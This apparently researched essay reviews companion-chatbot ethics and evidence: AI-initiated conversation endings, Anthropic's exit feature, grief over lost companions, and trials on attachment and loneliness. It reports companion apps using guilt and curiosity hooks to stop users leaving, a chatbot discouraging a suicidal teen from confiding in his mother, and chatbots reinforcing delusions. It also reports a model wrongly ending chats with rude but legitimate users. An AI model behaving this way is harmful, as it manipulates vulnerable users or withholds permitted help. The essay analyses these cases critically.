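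A randomised trial could test whether a companion's questions about friends help protect users against dependence, much as one could test the effect of "I miss you" messages. Half the users would get a companion that asks about their friends, and three months later researchers would compare how often each group had seen somebody in person. If the groups did not differ, companies could still defend the questions as a decent way to treat people, but they could no longer present them as protection against dependence.

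Defenders would then have to decide what a chatbot should do when a user hears the truth, agrees with it and carries on as before. A human friend whose honesty had changed nothing after a year might stop visiting, partly for her own sake. If a chatbot has no interests of its own to protect, it could leave only for Ruth's sake, and someone would have to show that she would be better off without it.

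## The view that a chatbot should sometimes end the relationship

People who think a chatbot should sometimes leave a user for the user's own sake propose very different kinds of ending. Some want a chatbot to close a conversation that is worsening a delusion or a crisis. Some would give companion chatbots a limited lifespan and tell users so from the start. Others would take a companion away from someone who is still dependent on it after milder measures have failed. Each proposal needs its own defence, since losing one conversation matters much less than losing a persona after two years.

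### Closing a conversation that does harm

Almost any chatbot will keep answering for as long as someone keeps writing. In *Why AI should be able to hang up on you*, an article for MIT Technology Review, O'Donnell (2025) argued that this endless supply of humanlike, authoritative text can feed delusions and worsen mental health crises, and that companies should therefore let their chatbots cut some people off. O'Donnell cited psychiatrists at King's College London who had documented cases in which people became convinced of false realities, or made harmful decisions, while talking to chatbots.

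Giada Pistilli, an ethicist who worked on the INTIMA benchmark, suggested to O'Donnell two triggers for cutting off a conversation: the chatbot is encouraging the user to shun people in their life, or delusional themes have appeared. The company would write the rule, and either the model or a separate monitoring system would apply it. The user would keep the account and could talk to the chatbot again later, though O'Donnell did not specify how long a company should keep someone out.

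Closing a thread can remove text that reinforces a delusion, which another careful reply can't do. A language model writes each reply from the text of the conversation so far. If a man and a chatbot have spent three hundred messages agreeing that he has a secret mission, that agreement makes up most of the text the model is using, and one sceptical sentence will have little effect. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A new conversation starts without the old text, but the product's memory may carry the mission over, so a company that closed the thread would also have to keep the delusion out of memory.

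A chatbot that can recognise a delusion should usually stop agreeing with it and challenge it before ending the relationship, because a challenge lets the user keep talking to the chatbot. Ending the relationship makes sense when challenges have failed, or when a monitoring system detects a problem that the model in the conversation keeps missing.

This is soft paternalism and is fairly easy to justify. A man who believes a chatbot has appointed him to save the world hasn't made an informed choice to keep talking to it. Under Feinberg's argument, a short interruption is permissible even when we just don't know whether someone is choosing freely.

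The case for ending the relationship is weaker when the user is in suicidal despair. A chatbot that helps build a delusion is part of the cause, so ending the conversation removes that part, but despair usually has causes that remain. O'Donnell used the example of Adam Raine, the teenager after whom California named its 2026 law. ChatGPT gave him crisis resources, but it also discouraged him from talking to his mother and kept talking with him for hours a day, in conversations that regularly turned to suicide. Ending those conversations would have been better than continuing them that way, but it would have been better still for the chatbot to urge him to talk to his mother and stay with him while he decided to.

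### The feature that lets Claude end a conversation

Anthropic has given some of its models the ability to end conversations, but for a different purpose. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) describes the feature as mainly exploratory work on the possible welfare of AI systems. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether Claude has interests that matter morally, and it regards the feature as a precaution with few drawbacks in case Claude does. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and a pattern of apparent distress with users who sought harmful content. It also tended to end such conversations in simulations that allowed it to.

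Anthropic directs Claude to end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts at redirection have failed, or when the user asks it to. Claude is told not to do so when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, which rules out the suicidal crises in which O'Donnell wanted chatbots to be able to stop. According to O'Donnell, Anthropic had no plans to use the feature to protect people.

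The user loses very little, because although they can't send new messages in the closed thread, they can start another at once or edit an earlier message and carry on from there. *Anthropic lets Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the ending is fairly trivial to get round. A mistaken ending is therefore easy to put right, but the feature would be a poor defence against delusion, because the man with the mission could go back one message and continue.

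Anthropic described letting Claude end conversations as an ongoing experiment in 2025. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that some Claude models can end conversations with abusive users on claude.ai, and lists this among steps the company took partly for Claude's wellbeing. *AI Can Hang Up Now It Still Takes the Abuse*, a small independent experiment, reports that the feature has since spread to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In *Claude Opus 5*, a July 2026 commentary on the newer model of that name, Mowshowitz notes that the model still told Anthropic's assessors that models should have a right to end conversations. The model also said in 97% of cases that its reports about itself were unreliable.

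The independent experiment tested how Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a tool for ending conversations, across 96 scripted exchanges. The instructions for the tool were modelled on Anthropic's.

- The model left all 12 conversations in which the user asked it to, and 8 of the 16 in which the user kept making harmful requests.
- It left none of the conversations in which a user pleaded with it to stay out of emotional dependence, and none of the 8 with a user in crisis.
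- It left 2 of the 12 in which the user was rude but only wanted help with a task.

The model had instructions to stay with anyone in distress, so the crisis result mostly shows that it followed them. Twelve cases are too few to give a reliable rate of mistaken endings, but the two that occurred show that a model can misjudge an irritable person even under narrow rules.

Critics have attacked the welfare rationale from opposite sides. A Lawfare article argued that Anthropic had made an error on its own terms, because if "Claude" means the instance that exists in one conversation, an exit lets Claude end its own life. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel opposes exit rights for AI altogether in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Against Treating Chatbots as Conscious*. Neither objection affects an ending meant to protect the user, because its justification doesn't depend on whether the machine feels anything.

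### What people write about losing a companion

In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, a study from the MIT Media Lab, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) examined how people react when a relationship with a chatbot ends. They collected 830,448 posts from five Reddit forums about chatbots and companions, and 307,717 of the posts still had usable text. They counted as "discontinuation" anything that substantially disrupted a user's connection to a companion, from deleting the app to an update that changed the persona's manner.

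Two of the researchers read 500 random posts and agreed that 50 were about an ending. They then had an OpenAI model search the whole collection, and it flagged 86,551 posts. That figure is probably too high, because the model flagged 68 of the 500 test posts and only 41 of those were among the researchers' 50. If one usable post in ten is about an ending, as in the sample, the forums contain about 31,000 such posts.

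The findings come from about 800 posts, which the researchers analysed by hand using grounded theory, a method that builds categories from the material rather than testing a preset hypothesis. They kept drawing new samples until two rounds in a row added nothing to their categories.

Many users thought of the companion as separate from the software that ran it. One wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." If an update made the persona colder, these users could believe that the real companion was still there and that the company had locked it away. People therefore reacted very differently to the same update, depending on how human they thought the companion was, whether they thought the change could be undone, and whom they held responsible. Poonsiriwong and colleagues sorted the posts into seven patterns.

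| Pattern | What the user thinks happened | Who or what changed things | Strength of feeling | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible loss | An update trapped or "lobotomised" the companion | Platform | Intense | Yes |
| Irreversible loss | The companion died for good when the model changed | Companion | Intense | No |
| Technical disruption | The chatbot has a temporary glitch | Platform or companion | Moderate | Yes |
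| Forced breakup | The companion left, but the company made it do so | Platform | Intense | Yes |
| Breakup by the companion | The companion decided to leave | Companion | Moderate to intense | Unclear |
| User ends a strong attachment | The user broke up with the companion | User | Intense | Unclear |
| User ends a weak attachment | The user stopped using a service | User | Mild | Unclear |

Users who thought the loss of a companion was reversible kept trying to reverse it. One repeatedly loaded old conversations and letters into new chats, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and described this as an addiction. Users who thought the loss was final more often looked back on it, accepted it and moved on. This suggests that a company that decides to end a companion should end it clearly rather than leave a colder version with the same name. The evidence isn't conclusive,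 because people who have begun to recover may find it easier to call a loss final.

The abstract reports greater closure when users ended the relationship themselves, but the paper's summary table seems to contradict this. For both patterns in which the user leaves, the table lists the common response as attempts at fixing, or being "stuck in the loop". However, it lists that response for all seven patterns, including irreversible loss, where the researchers write elsewhere that users tended towards acceptance. Because this column hardly varies, it can't be used to distinguish the patterns, so the written findings are the better guide. In those findings, people who had chosen to leave asked for less help, made fewer attempts at repair and were more likely to move on.

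Even so, this is modest evidence that choosing an ending makes it easier to bear. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found relatively few endings of this kind, and someone who deletes an app and feels fine has little reason to write about it on Reddit. People who chose to leave were probably also readier to leave. One user left a companion that had helped them realise they were transgender and come out, because they wanted to live that life offline, but the ending still hurt. The paper opens with a married father who uninstalled an app because he was spending more and more time in its fantasy world, and then felt empty and "broken".

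### A companion with a planned lifespan

The researchers concluded that designers should plan endings from the start, and they drew prototype screens based on four principles to show how. They made the companion a cloud because people already expect clouds to form and disperse, and few users would see one as a romantic partner.

The principle of closure is that endings should be explicit and, where possible, the user's own decision. One screen invites a user who has contacted a friend despite social anxiety to think about finishing with the companion. In another, the cloud proposes an ending and tells the user that the things practised there "leave with you, not with me". A farewell ritual then acknowledges that the companion meant something but states that it was not real.

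Restoration means leaving room both for grief and for getting on with life. For this, the researchers drew on the Dual Process Model, a theory of bereavement in which healthy grieving alternates between the two. After the ending, the app invites the user to explore "a new story" and shows how they have already used their social skills, such as by checking in with family.

Under the principle of practice, the app uses role-play as rehearsal. A user who is nervous about approaching someone at lunch tries it out on a fictional character, then talks over what was hard. A clear label and an exit button stay on the screen throughout the role-play. Under the principle of relatedness, the app directs the user to other people, suggesting that they contact a friend they haven't spoken to for a while and giving them a place to write the message.

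Such a companion could end the relationship on a set date, when the user reaches a goal or, as in some of the screens, when the user shows signs of managing better with people. The user would agree to the limit at the outset, but the company would set the terms. The researchers suggest that companies let users keep a readable record of the relationship. Nobody has shown that any of this works. The researchers offered the screens as illustrations for designers to discuss and had not tested them.

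One clear advantage of a fixed end date over the other endings in this section is that the user agrees to it before any attachment can distort the choice. Someone who has just moved to a new city might welcome a companion for twelve weeks and be glad in week ten that it was nearly over. Ending the relationship when the user makes social progress is a worse idea, because if Ruth knew that good news about Dana brought the last day closer, she would have a reason to stop mentioning Dana.

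Also, not everyone wants practice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that their designs assume "destinations that may not exist for all users", and they leave open whether the designs respect people who prefer a relationship with an AI. A housebound widow who has outlived her friends doesn't need practice making new ones. A company can offer a companion that expires without restricting anybody, but a law that made every companion expire would be hard paternalism towards the widow, and probably cruel.

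### Withdrawing a companion when dependence persists

Some users will stay dependent on a companion even if it never flatters or pleads and asks about their friends. Defenders of ending the relationship think a company that can see this dependence shouldn't keep providing the companion indefinitely, especially if it charges a monthly fee.

A fair version of this view would require more than long hours of use. The user would have to have tried to cut down and failed, the companion would have to be crowding out sleep, work or other people, and gentler steps would have to have made no difference. Those steps might include removing features that prolong conversations, describing the pattern plainly to users, letting users set their own limits, and then pausing conversations for a few days. Ruth doesn't meet this standard, because there is no sign that she has tried to stop.

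Who should decide when to end the relationship is harder to settle. The company knows little about a user's life beyond the app, and it has a financial reason to keep a paying customer, or to drop one whose troubles might lead to a lawsuit. A clinician could judge better, but only if the user cooperates, and a user who cooperates may not need anyone to force her to stop using the chatbot.

The user is often the best person to decide, in advance, whether to end the relationship. British gambling law offers a model. People can put themselves on a national register called GAMSTOP for between six months and five years, and every licensed online gambling company must then turn them away. A companion app could similarly let a user lock herself out for six months, with no way to reverse it early. This respects her considered choice over a later impulse, so it is hardly paternalistic. A voluntary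 lockout does not help a user who understands what is happening and refuses to stop, and withdrawing her companion would be hard paternalism.

Whoever decides to end the relationship, the user should get notice, their records, the name of a person or service to turn to, and a way to appeal to someone at the company. Therapists must also prepare clients before ending therapy, although a therapist, unlike the chatbot or the company, has met the client.

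Companies seldom give up a product because its users have become dependent, but Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe* describes an exception. Luke Whiting and Max Ockner ran AI personas on Instagram that asked users for a few dollars after a certain number of messages. As thousands of messages came in, the founders noticed that some users were close to homelessness or had thoughts of self-harm, and that a few were chatting incessantly, so they shut the project down.

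Closing a chatbot for everyone spares a company from judging individual users, but it also takes the chatbot away from people it wasn't harming. Whiting and Ockner could close theirs because their project was tiny. A company that earned most of its money from people who used its chatbot constantly would find the decision much harder.

### Abandonment at the worst moment

A user in distress may take being cut off by a chatbot as one more rejection. Pistilli told O'Donnell that just stopping the conversation can be dangerous when a dependency or an extreme bond has formed. OpenAI told O'Donnell that experts had said continued dialogue might be better than cutting people off. Its 2025 rules for models forbade them from quitting a conversation about mental health.

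People who think a chatbot should sometimes end the relationship can accept most of this as a limit on when and how it does so. A chatbot shouldn't leave a suicidal user unless a person has taken over. If its replies have become dangerous, the company can close the thread and immediately open a new one that starts with the crisis rather than three hundred messages of shared despair. The man with the secret mission might get a short explanation, a phone number to call and an invitation to come back tomorrow.

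A company should also need stronger evidence when the user has more to lose. A user whose thread is wrongly closed loses a few minutes and is annoyed, as the frustrated users in the Claude experiment would have been. Wrongly removing a persona does harm that an apology can do little to repair. Companies can therefore accept some mistakes when they close threads, but very few when they remove companions.

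This reply doesn't help people who have nobody else. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found users who described a companion as the only place where they could safely explore their sexuality, gender identity or mental health, and the researchers don't advocate taking away what may be someone's only support. For these users, withdrawal would have to wait until other help was in place. The phone number of a clinic with an eight-month waiting list wouldn't be enough, so in practice the companion would often have to remain available.

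### A threatened exit as a hook

A persona that can leave can also threaten to leave. Companion apps already plead with users who say goodbye. Julian De Freitas studied farewells on five popular apps, and in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) he explains that curiosity kept people talking more effectively than guilt did. For example, a persona might say it had one more thing to tell the user before they went. People were bad at recognizing this as manipulation, and those who stayed longer didn't enjoy the app more.

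An expiry date would provide plenty of such material. A persona with three days to live could beg for one more evening, and the company could sell another month for $20. Karpas recalls that children and adults became extremely attached to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. People might similarly cling harder to a companion whose life was visibly running out.

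Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users rarely tried to undo an ending they thought the companion had chosen, but fought endings they blamed on the company. A company might therefore be tempted to have the persona announce that it had decided to move on. This would probably prevent many complaints, but it would be a lie about who had made the decision. The prototype in which the cloud proposes the ending comes uncomfortably close to this.

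A company can avoid most of this by keeping the ending out of the persona's story. It should give notice in its own name, outside the conversation. The persona shouldn't plead, bargain or hint that better behaviour would make it stay, and nobody should be able to buy extra time. An auditor could check whether a company follows these rules. The rules would make endings duller, and people who love a companion might find a plain notice cold. They could still have an affectionate last conversation, provided the persona didn't use it to keep them from leaving.

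### Moving to a worse product

If one service ends a relationship, the user may continue it on another. Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied Reddit users who moved companions between services by copying character descriptions, chat logs and saved memories. One had partly "reincarnated" a companion on Google's Gemini. Others asked for help getting round restrictions, which they regarded as obstacles between them and the real companion.

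A user who leaves a cautious company may end up with a careless one. If Ruth's app dropped her, she could be talking to something like her old companion within days, on a service that has no crisis protocol and sends "I miss you" messages every morning. The right to export a persona, which otherwise protects users, would make the move easier.

Defenders can reply that a company isn't obliged to keep serving a determined user just because she can go elsewhere. A bar may refuse a drunk customer even if there is another bar across the road. Switching also takes some effort, and a few weeks without the companion may be enough for a user who was already half inclined to stop. But the bar's customer can come back another day, whereas a user whose companion persona is permanently removed has good reason to rebuild it elsewhere.

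A shared register like the one for gambling would close some of these routes for people who had asked to be kept out. It would work less well for companion chatbots, because a general-purpose assistant can play a companion on request, and some people run models on their own computers, where no company can turn them away. An imperfect barrier may still help someone who wants to quit, but a user who doesn't want to will soon get round it. Before a company withdraws her companion, it should therefore consider where she is likely to go and whether she would be safer staying.

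## Does attachment to a chatbot harm people?

Whether Ruth would be better off without her companion depends partly on how her attachment affects her. People who want limits for everyone think attachment often turns into dependence and crowds out friends. Defenders of adult choice doubt that this happens to most users, and think adults should be free to take the risk anyway. In trials lasting one to six weeks, researchers have mostly found little lasting change in loneliness or wellbeing. In surveys lasting about a year, they have found that people who use chatbots more for company fare slightly worse. A warm chatbot can make people more attached within a month, but nobody has yet shown that the attachment harms the average user.

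### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

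By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. Because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, the researchers had no comparison group and could not rule out holidays or the time of year as the cause of either change.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent, even after adjusting for their starting levels. The link was strongest for dependence, with a coefficient of 0.10 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.03 for loneliness on a four-point scale. But the researchers assigned only the topic and the type of chatbot. Participants chose how long to talk, so someone having a bad month may have talked longer as a result. The trial also had no users like Ruth, who spends three hours a day. The average participant spent about five minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user spent 28.

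The random assignments gave more mixed results. For the same amount of use, people assigned to either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to text. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. Even the randomized comparison between voice and text is imperfect, because people given a voice talked for longer, so adjusting for time removes part of any effect the voice had.

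A later analysis of the same trial, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), provides stronger evidence. It examined whether participants preferred to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among people assigned personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% over the month and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who chose their own topics, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people assigned non-personal topics. Because the groups were assigned at random, the difference between them probably comes from the conversations.

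Shi and colleagues call this path dependence: a good experience with AI support makes people more likely to choose AI the next time, and over the years they may invest less in friends. The trial supports only the first step, and only through the preferences participants reported, since nobody checked whom they actually turned to. Participants may also have correctly learned that a chatbot is decent at discussing their problems. Personal topics were associated with lower dependence on the questionnaire, so a person can come to prefer AI for some conversations without becoming dependent on it.

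### A chatbot that tries to bond

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial that tested attachment more directly, by varying how strongly the chatbot encouraged a relationship. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, by adjusting its internal activity. The versions ranged from cold and formal to one that expressed emotions and claimed to have experiences of its own. The researchers also randomly assigned whether the topics were emotional or political and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations.

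The warmer versions increased attachment. People who used them scored 6 points higher out of 100 on sadness when conversations ended, and about 6 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future. People also rated the warmer versions more engaging than the colder ones, but the gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

After a month, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The estimated effect was zero, give or take 0.05 standard deviations, which is tiny (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average). The effect on loneliness and social connection was nearly as close to zero. Both results are strong evidence that warmth had no effect on average, at least in short daily chats over four weeks with a model much smaller than the leading ones.

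Kirk and colleagues were more worried by a pattern in individual users. Over the month, 23% of participants came to like the AI less but want it more, judged by their sadness when conversations ended. Psychologists associate this split with addiction. The researchers would expect one more person to show it for every 23 given a warm version rather than a cold one. That is a difference of about four percentage points, so most of the people who showed the pattern would probably have shown it with a cold chatbot too. The risk was higher when a warm chatbot discussed emotional topics, with one extra case for every 11 people. The pattern is a reason to run longer trials, but it is too weak a sign to diagnose dependence in anyone.

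Talking about emotions did not help people's emotional health either. Those assigned emotional topics ended the month 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those assigned politics. Compared with 1,506 people in a separate trial who had talked to an AI only once, the political group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same. This comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, but it suggests that emotional conversations failed to help rather than did harm.

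The model's memory had almost no effect on participants' attachment and none on their health, although they could tell when it remembered them. The American Psychological Association wants companies to limit chatbots' memory to prevent dependence, and Shi and colleagues want regulators to cap it in emotional conversations. This trial gives little reason to expect either limit to help much, though it lasted only a month, which may be too short for a shared history to build up.

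### Compared with what?

Both of these trials mainly compared one kind of chatbot with another. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared a companion app with word games. They randomly assigned 183 American adults to either chat to Replika or play games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which guards against choosing the most striking result afterwards. The 155 people who finished did their task on more than six days a week.

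Replika users and word-game players did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the task had on their relationships. Replika users reported a stronger desire for company after one and two weeks (about 1.9 on a five-point scale, against 1.5 for the players), but the difference had disappeared by the end. Four weeks later, 22% of the Replika group were still using the app, while 62% of the other group were still playing word games.

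People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to think it had affected their relationships, mostly for the better, but their social health scores didn't change any more than other people's. Guingrich and Graziano also identified a more vulnerable group of 31 users, who had more mental health problems, were lonelier and had lower self-esteem. These users reported no greater impact than the rest.

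The trial's main weakness is its small size. With fewer than 80 people in each group, it could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, and a difference of that size would be large after only three weeks of use. The researchers also asked participants, for their own security, not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which discouraged the personal disclosures that attachment usually depends on.

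*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) describes a preregistered trial with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, they either texted a randomly chosen first-year student, texted a chatbot called Sam or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The team had designed Sam to be an ideal friend who listened and checked in. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a reduction of about 9%. Sam was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, although students were in a less negative mood after talking to it.

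Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Li thinks students gained from being able to give support as well as receive it, which would fit the results, but the trial didn't test that explanation separately. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, mentions two other possible explanations: the paired students had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, and a fellow student can invite you to a study group. A third of the paired students exchanged contact details at the end. Most participants also weren't very lonely to begin with.

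This trial shows that a chatbot is a poor substitute for a willing classmate, but it does not show that chatbots make people lonely. Many people who turn to chatbots have no such classmate. Elizabeth Dunn, the psychologist who supervised the work, said that chatbot companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly.

Other comparisons favour chatbots. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a session with a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube. De Freitas's later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, adds that the relief recurred over a week of daily use but didn't accumulate. In a six-week study described in the review, students given a wellness companion became less lonely, and felt closer to their university, than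 students given nothing. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with another activity, because being given anything at all can raise people's spirits.

### What happens over a year

Friendships rarely collapse in four weeks, so longer surveys matter even though their participants weren't randomly assigned to use chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

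Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. This analysis measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, low connection still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict lower connection. They call the analysis exploratory and urge caution. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

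In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Americans who had chosen to use the companion app Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how far the chatbots had become part of users' daily lives, how much users used them for companionship, and how freely users confided in them. They scored wellbeing by averaging answers to six questions on topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and support from others.

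Losing 63% of a sample can ruin a study if those who leave differ from those who stay. Nearly all of the loss here had a fairly innocent cause. About 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website that had recruited them, so the researchers couldn't contact them. But the people who returned had used chatbots less intensively at the start, and had lower wellbeing then, than those who didn't return.

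The researchers used a Heckman correction to adjust for dropout. They first used what they knew at the start, including how many tasks each person had completed on Prolific, to estimate that person's chance of returning. From this they calculated a value for each returning participant, which is larger for people who had seemed unlikely to come back, and added it to the equations that predicted wellbeing. If some hidden trait affected both who returned and how they were doing, adding this value should remove much of the resulting bias. The task count is useful because it strongly predicts who returns and probably has little to do with wellbeing. The method still depends on the model being right, and it can't show what happened to the 743 people who didn't return.

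Among people who answered both surveys, those who used chatbots more heavily at the second had slightly lower wellbeing, after adjusting for their wellbeing a year earlier. Zhang and colleagues propose that chatbots displace human company. In their model, people whose use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others face to face, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Multiplying these two associations gives a very small effect on wellbeing through lost human contact, about −0.02.

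The estimates don't support the abstract's claim that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link between chatbots and wellbeing. Taken at face value, they imply that lost contact accounts for only about a quarter of the link. For intensity of use, the part of the link that does not pass through human contact was about −0.06, three times the part that does. The −0.06 figure was not statistically significant, so the true value could be zero, but the result doesn't show that it is.

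A more basic problem is that the researchers asked about face-to-face contact only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use and wellbeing. They therefore had to assume that chatbot use reduces contact and that less contact then reduces wellbeing. A man whose wife has just left him might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to Character.AI more, without the app having caused any of it. The researchers also re-ran the analysis with simulated figures for chatbot use between the two surveys. The link between use and wellbeing weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start, though it never changed direction. We would expect this if much of the link reflected what was happening in people's lives at the time of the second survey.

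### Who gains and who loses

An average near zero could mean that chatbots do almost nothing, or that they help some people and harm others. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, tried to separate different kinds of user. They reanalysed a survey of 467 adults in Britain and the United States who talked to AI socially, three quarters of them on general-purpose assistants. They used a statistical method to group people who gave similar answers about how useful they found the AI, how enriching and close the relationship felt, whether they thought the AI could feel, and how far it had become part of their sense of self.

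| Group | Share of users | Relationship with the AI | Loneliness (1–7) | Feeling close and cared for (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | Very close, and very useful | 2.63 | 6.00 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | Fairly close | 3.39 | 5.10 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | Moderate on most measures | 3.92 | 4.29 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | Useful, with little closeness | 3.40 | 3.05 |
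| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | A tool | 4.05 | 2.67 |

The most attached users were the least lonely, which is the opposite of what we would expect if strong attachment usually isolated people. On average, they were undecided about whether the AI could feel, scoring 3.94 out of 7, so they didn't hold clearly mistaken beliefs about it either.

The researchers used people's closeness to an AI to sort them into groups. These groups explained 34% of the variation in feeling close and cared for, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The 34% figure is weaker evidence because people were rating how talking to the AI affected their sense of closeness, which overlaps with how the groups were formed. The 4% figure matters more because loneliness is a better guide to the rest of someone's life.

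The survey can't show who gains or loses from a companion, because participants answered it only once. Perhaps the bond made these users less lonely, or perhaps people with good friends can enjoy a companion without needing much from it. The most attached group contained only about 30 people. The survey also covered only current users, so it missed anyone who had deleted their companion after it made them miserable.

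*AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports on a survey in which users with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower wellbeing. But Dunn thinks companions might help isolated people most. Both could be right if companions comfort isolated people in the moment but also make them less likely to look for company. Nobody has run a large trial with isolated people to find out.

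Even users in similar relationships report very different results. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, concludes that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user is already in, for better or worse. Thirty interviews can't establish how often the effect is good or bad, but they suggest that it won't be the same for everyone.

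### Why short trials and long surveys disagree

Most people in the trials had not sought out a companion chatbot. In the MIT trial, 72% had never used one, and most of the people Guingrich and Graziano assigned to Replika stopped using it soon after the payments ended. Everyone in the Character.AI study, by contrast, had chosen the app, and half had used it for more than a year. The trials are therefore good evidence about what happens when an ordinary person tries a chatbot, but weak evidence about people who are already devoted to one.

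The surveys include devoted users, but it is hard to tell from them what caused those users' problems. People who choose a companion may already be lonely, and Folk and Dunn's results suggest that they often are. Researchers can adjust for loneliness at the start, but not for a divorce or an illness they never asked about, which makes companions look worse than they are. The surveys can also make companions look better than they are, by missing people who did so badly that they stopped answering.

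Averages can hide both benefit and harm. If a companion raised the wellbeing of one user in five by half a standard deviation and lowered it by the same amount for another one in five, a trial would find an average effect of zero. The same person can also gain in one way and lose in another. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research with that result. A study that measures only mood or only time with friends can therefore make companions look better or worse for users than they are.

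The right comparison depends on what a person would otherwise be doing. If Ruth would spend the evening with Dana, the trial with a human peer is the most relevant. If she would watch television, the YouTube comparison is closer. A housebound widow might otherwise have no company, so for her it is fair to compare a chatbot with nothing, even though that is normally an easy test to pass.

A better trial would recruit people who already spend an hour or more a day with a companion chatbot, ask a random half to cut down for three months, and record how lonely everyone felt and how often they saw other people. It would have to support those who found the loss distressing, and it would miss people who refused to cut down, who may be the most dependent. But it would test the kind of attachment in dispute, unlike a trial that assigns people a chatbot to use for five minutes a day.

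### What each view needs to be true

The studies don't show that attachment harms ordinary adults often enough to justify limits for everyone, including those who are fine. They give more support to a rule about how chatbots are designed. In the British trial, a chatbot that expressed feelings and claimed experiences made people more attached and left them no better off a month later, so most users would probably lose little if chatbots did less of this. Someone who chose a companion for its warmth might lose more than the trial's participants would.

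The case for holding companies to a therapist's duties depends less on this research, because a company can owe its users privacy and fair notice even if they come to no harm. The duty to notice when someone is getting worse does assume that some users get worse. The surveys are consistent with that, and a trial that finds an average effect of zero doesn't rule it out.

The argument for letting adults choose depends on users choosing fairly freely, even if companions may do some harm. The finding that most challenges this argument is that some people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. If that pattern grew stronger over a year, it would be a reason for soft paternalism towards the people who showed it. So far, many users seem able to leave. About a quarter of the Character.AI users who answered the second survey had stopped using it.

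A chatbot that behaves like an honest friend would have to comfort people and strengthen their other relationships at the same time. The six-week student study is encouraging on this point, but the MIT trial is less so. Its text version mentioned the value of human connection in 23% of its messages, more often than either voice version did, yet its users were more dependent than voice users after the same amount of use. The versions differed in many other ways, so the reminders may still have helped a little, but they were evidently not enough to make text the safer version.

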